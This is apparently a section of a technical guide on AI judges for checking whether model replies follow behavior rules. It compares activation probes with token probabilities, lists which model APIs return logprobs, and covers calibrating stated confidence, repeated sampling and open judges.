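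Gulati and Wunder compared a probe with token probabilities on mathematics answers that the judge assessed without reasoning first. The probe ranked the answers better in five of six combinations of model and dataset. When only 5% of answers could be reviewed, the probe caught more errors in all six, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. They report no calibration measure for either score.

The probe lost this advantage when it was trained on one mathematics dataset and tested on the other. Its AUROC fell in all six cases, by 0.04 to 0.27, and the judge's yes-probability then outperformed it in five of them. For Llama 3.1 on the harder problems, a probe trained on those problems scored 0.865, one trained on the other dataset scored 0.595, and the yes-probability, which needs no training, scored 0.696. The two datasets also differed in the numerical precision of the model's weights and in the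 length limit for answers, so the drop may not be due to the subject matter.

Both datasets were mathematical, whereas two behavior rules can have almost nothing in common. A probe trained on "refusals must not be judgmental" may therefore be of little use for checking whether replies cite their sources. Gulati and Wunder trained on thousands of labelled answers per dataset, and few developers have that many for each rule. Their probe may also have learned to predict the judge's own assessment, since it reads the judge's activations and the judge is usually right. If so, it can't catch mistakes the judge makes with high confidence.

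### Which models return token probabilities

For many of the most capable judges, the choice between the two signals doesn't arise. Hsiao lists what the companies' interfaces returned for models released up to March 2026:

| Model | Token probabilities | Alternatives listed per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes | Up to 20 |
| o1, GPT-5 | No | None |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Depends on settings | Up to 5 |
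| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | None |
| All Claude models | No | None |

GPT-5.2 appears to provide token probabilities only when reasoning is off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message stating that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". According to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-5.2*, developers can set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which is also the default. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who switched reasoning off got the probabilities for ordinary text, but the results were empty whenever the model had to answer in a fixed JSON format. A judge prompt for these models should therefore ask for a bare "yes" or "no".

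The other OpenAI rows also have some support. Users in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* report that no reasoning model since o1-preview has returned token probabilities and that GPT-5 doesn't either. Domingues and colleagues hit the same five-token limit when choosing judges for EMERGE. These are users' reports, and OpenAI could change the behavior without notice.

Hsiao's table is the only evidence for Claude and the Gemini 3 models. Google also offers more than one interface, and their features differ. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin got an error when requesting token probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through the OpenAI-compatible interface, and a reply on Google's forum confirmed that it didn't support them yet. A single test request to the exact model and interface, with the intended settings, is more reliable than any published list.

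### Soft labels from a closed judge

If the interface returns only text, a developer can use stated confidence, repeated sampling, or an open model as the judge.

Stated confidence is the least expensive method to run, at one call per reply, and it is easy to correct because the judge uses only a few distinct values. Suppose a developer labels 400 replies by hand, the judge wrote "yes, 95" for 120 of them, and 96 of those 120 comply. Every later "yes, 95" then becomes 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.04. Each common value gets its own entry in a lookup table, and rare values can share an entry with their neighbors. This corrects the calibration without assuming that the judge's errors follow any formula. It can't distinguish between replies with the same stated confidence, and it needs redoing when the company replaces the model.

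Repeated sampling takes several times as much compute and is less well calibrated than one might hope. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, going from 10 votes to 30 lowered Gemma's ECE only from 0.140 to 0.137. Radharapu and colleagues tried between 5 and 30 votes at a range of temperatures and settled on ten votes at a temperature of 0.7, but votes were still worse calibrated than stated confidence for Llama 70B on three of the four tests. Unlike a single stated number, votes let a developer compare opposing arguments. If a judge concludes "complies" in six runs and "does not comply" in four, the developer can read the reasoning on each side and may find that the rule itself is ambiguous.

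An open judge gives access to the full output distribution, a choice of temperature, and activations for a probe. It also stays the same until the developer changes it, so a correction fitted once remains valid for the same kind of replies. However, it may apply a difficult rule less accurately than the best closed models do.

A developer can also combine the two by training a small open model to predict the closed judge's verdicts in a single token, as StrongREJECT did. The small model also learns the closed judge's mistakes, so the developer still needs human labels to measure how often the replies actually comply.
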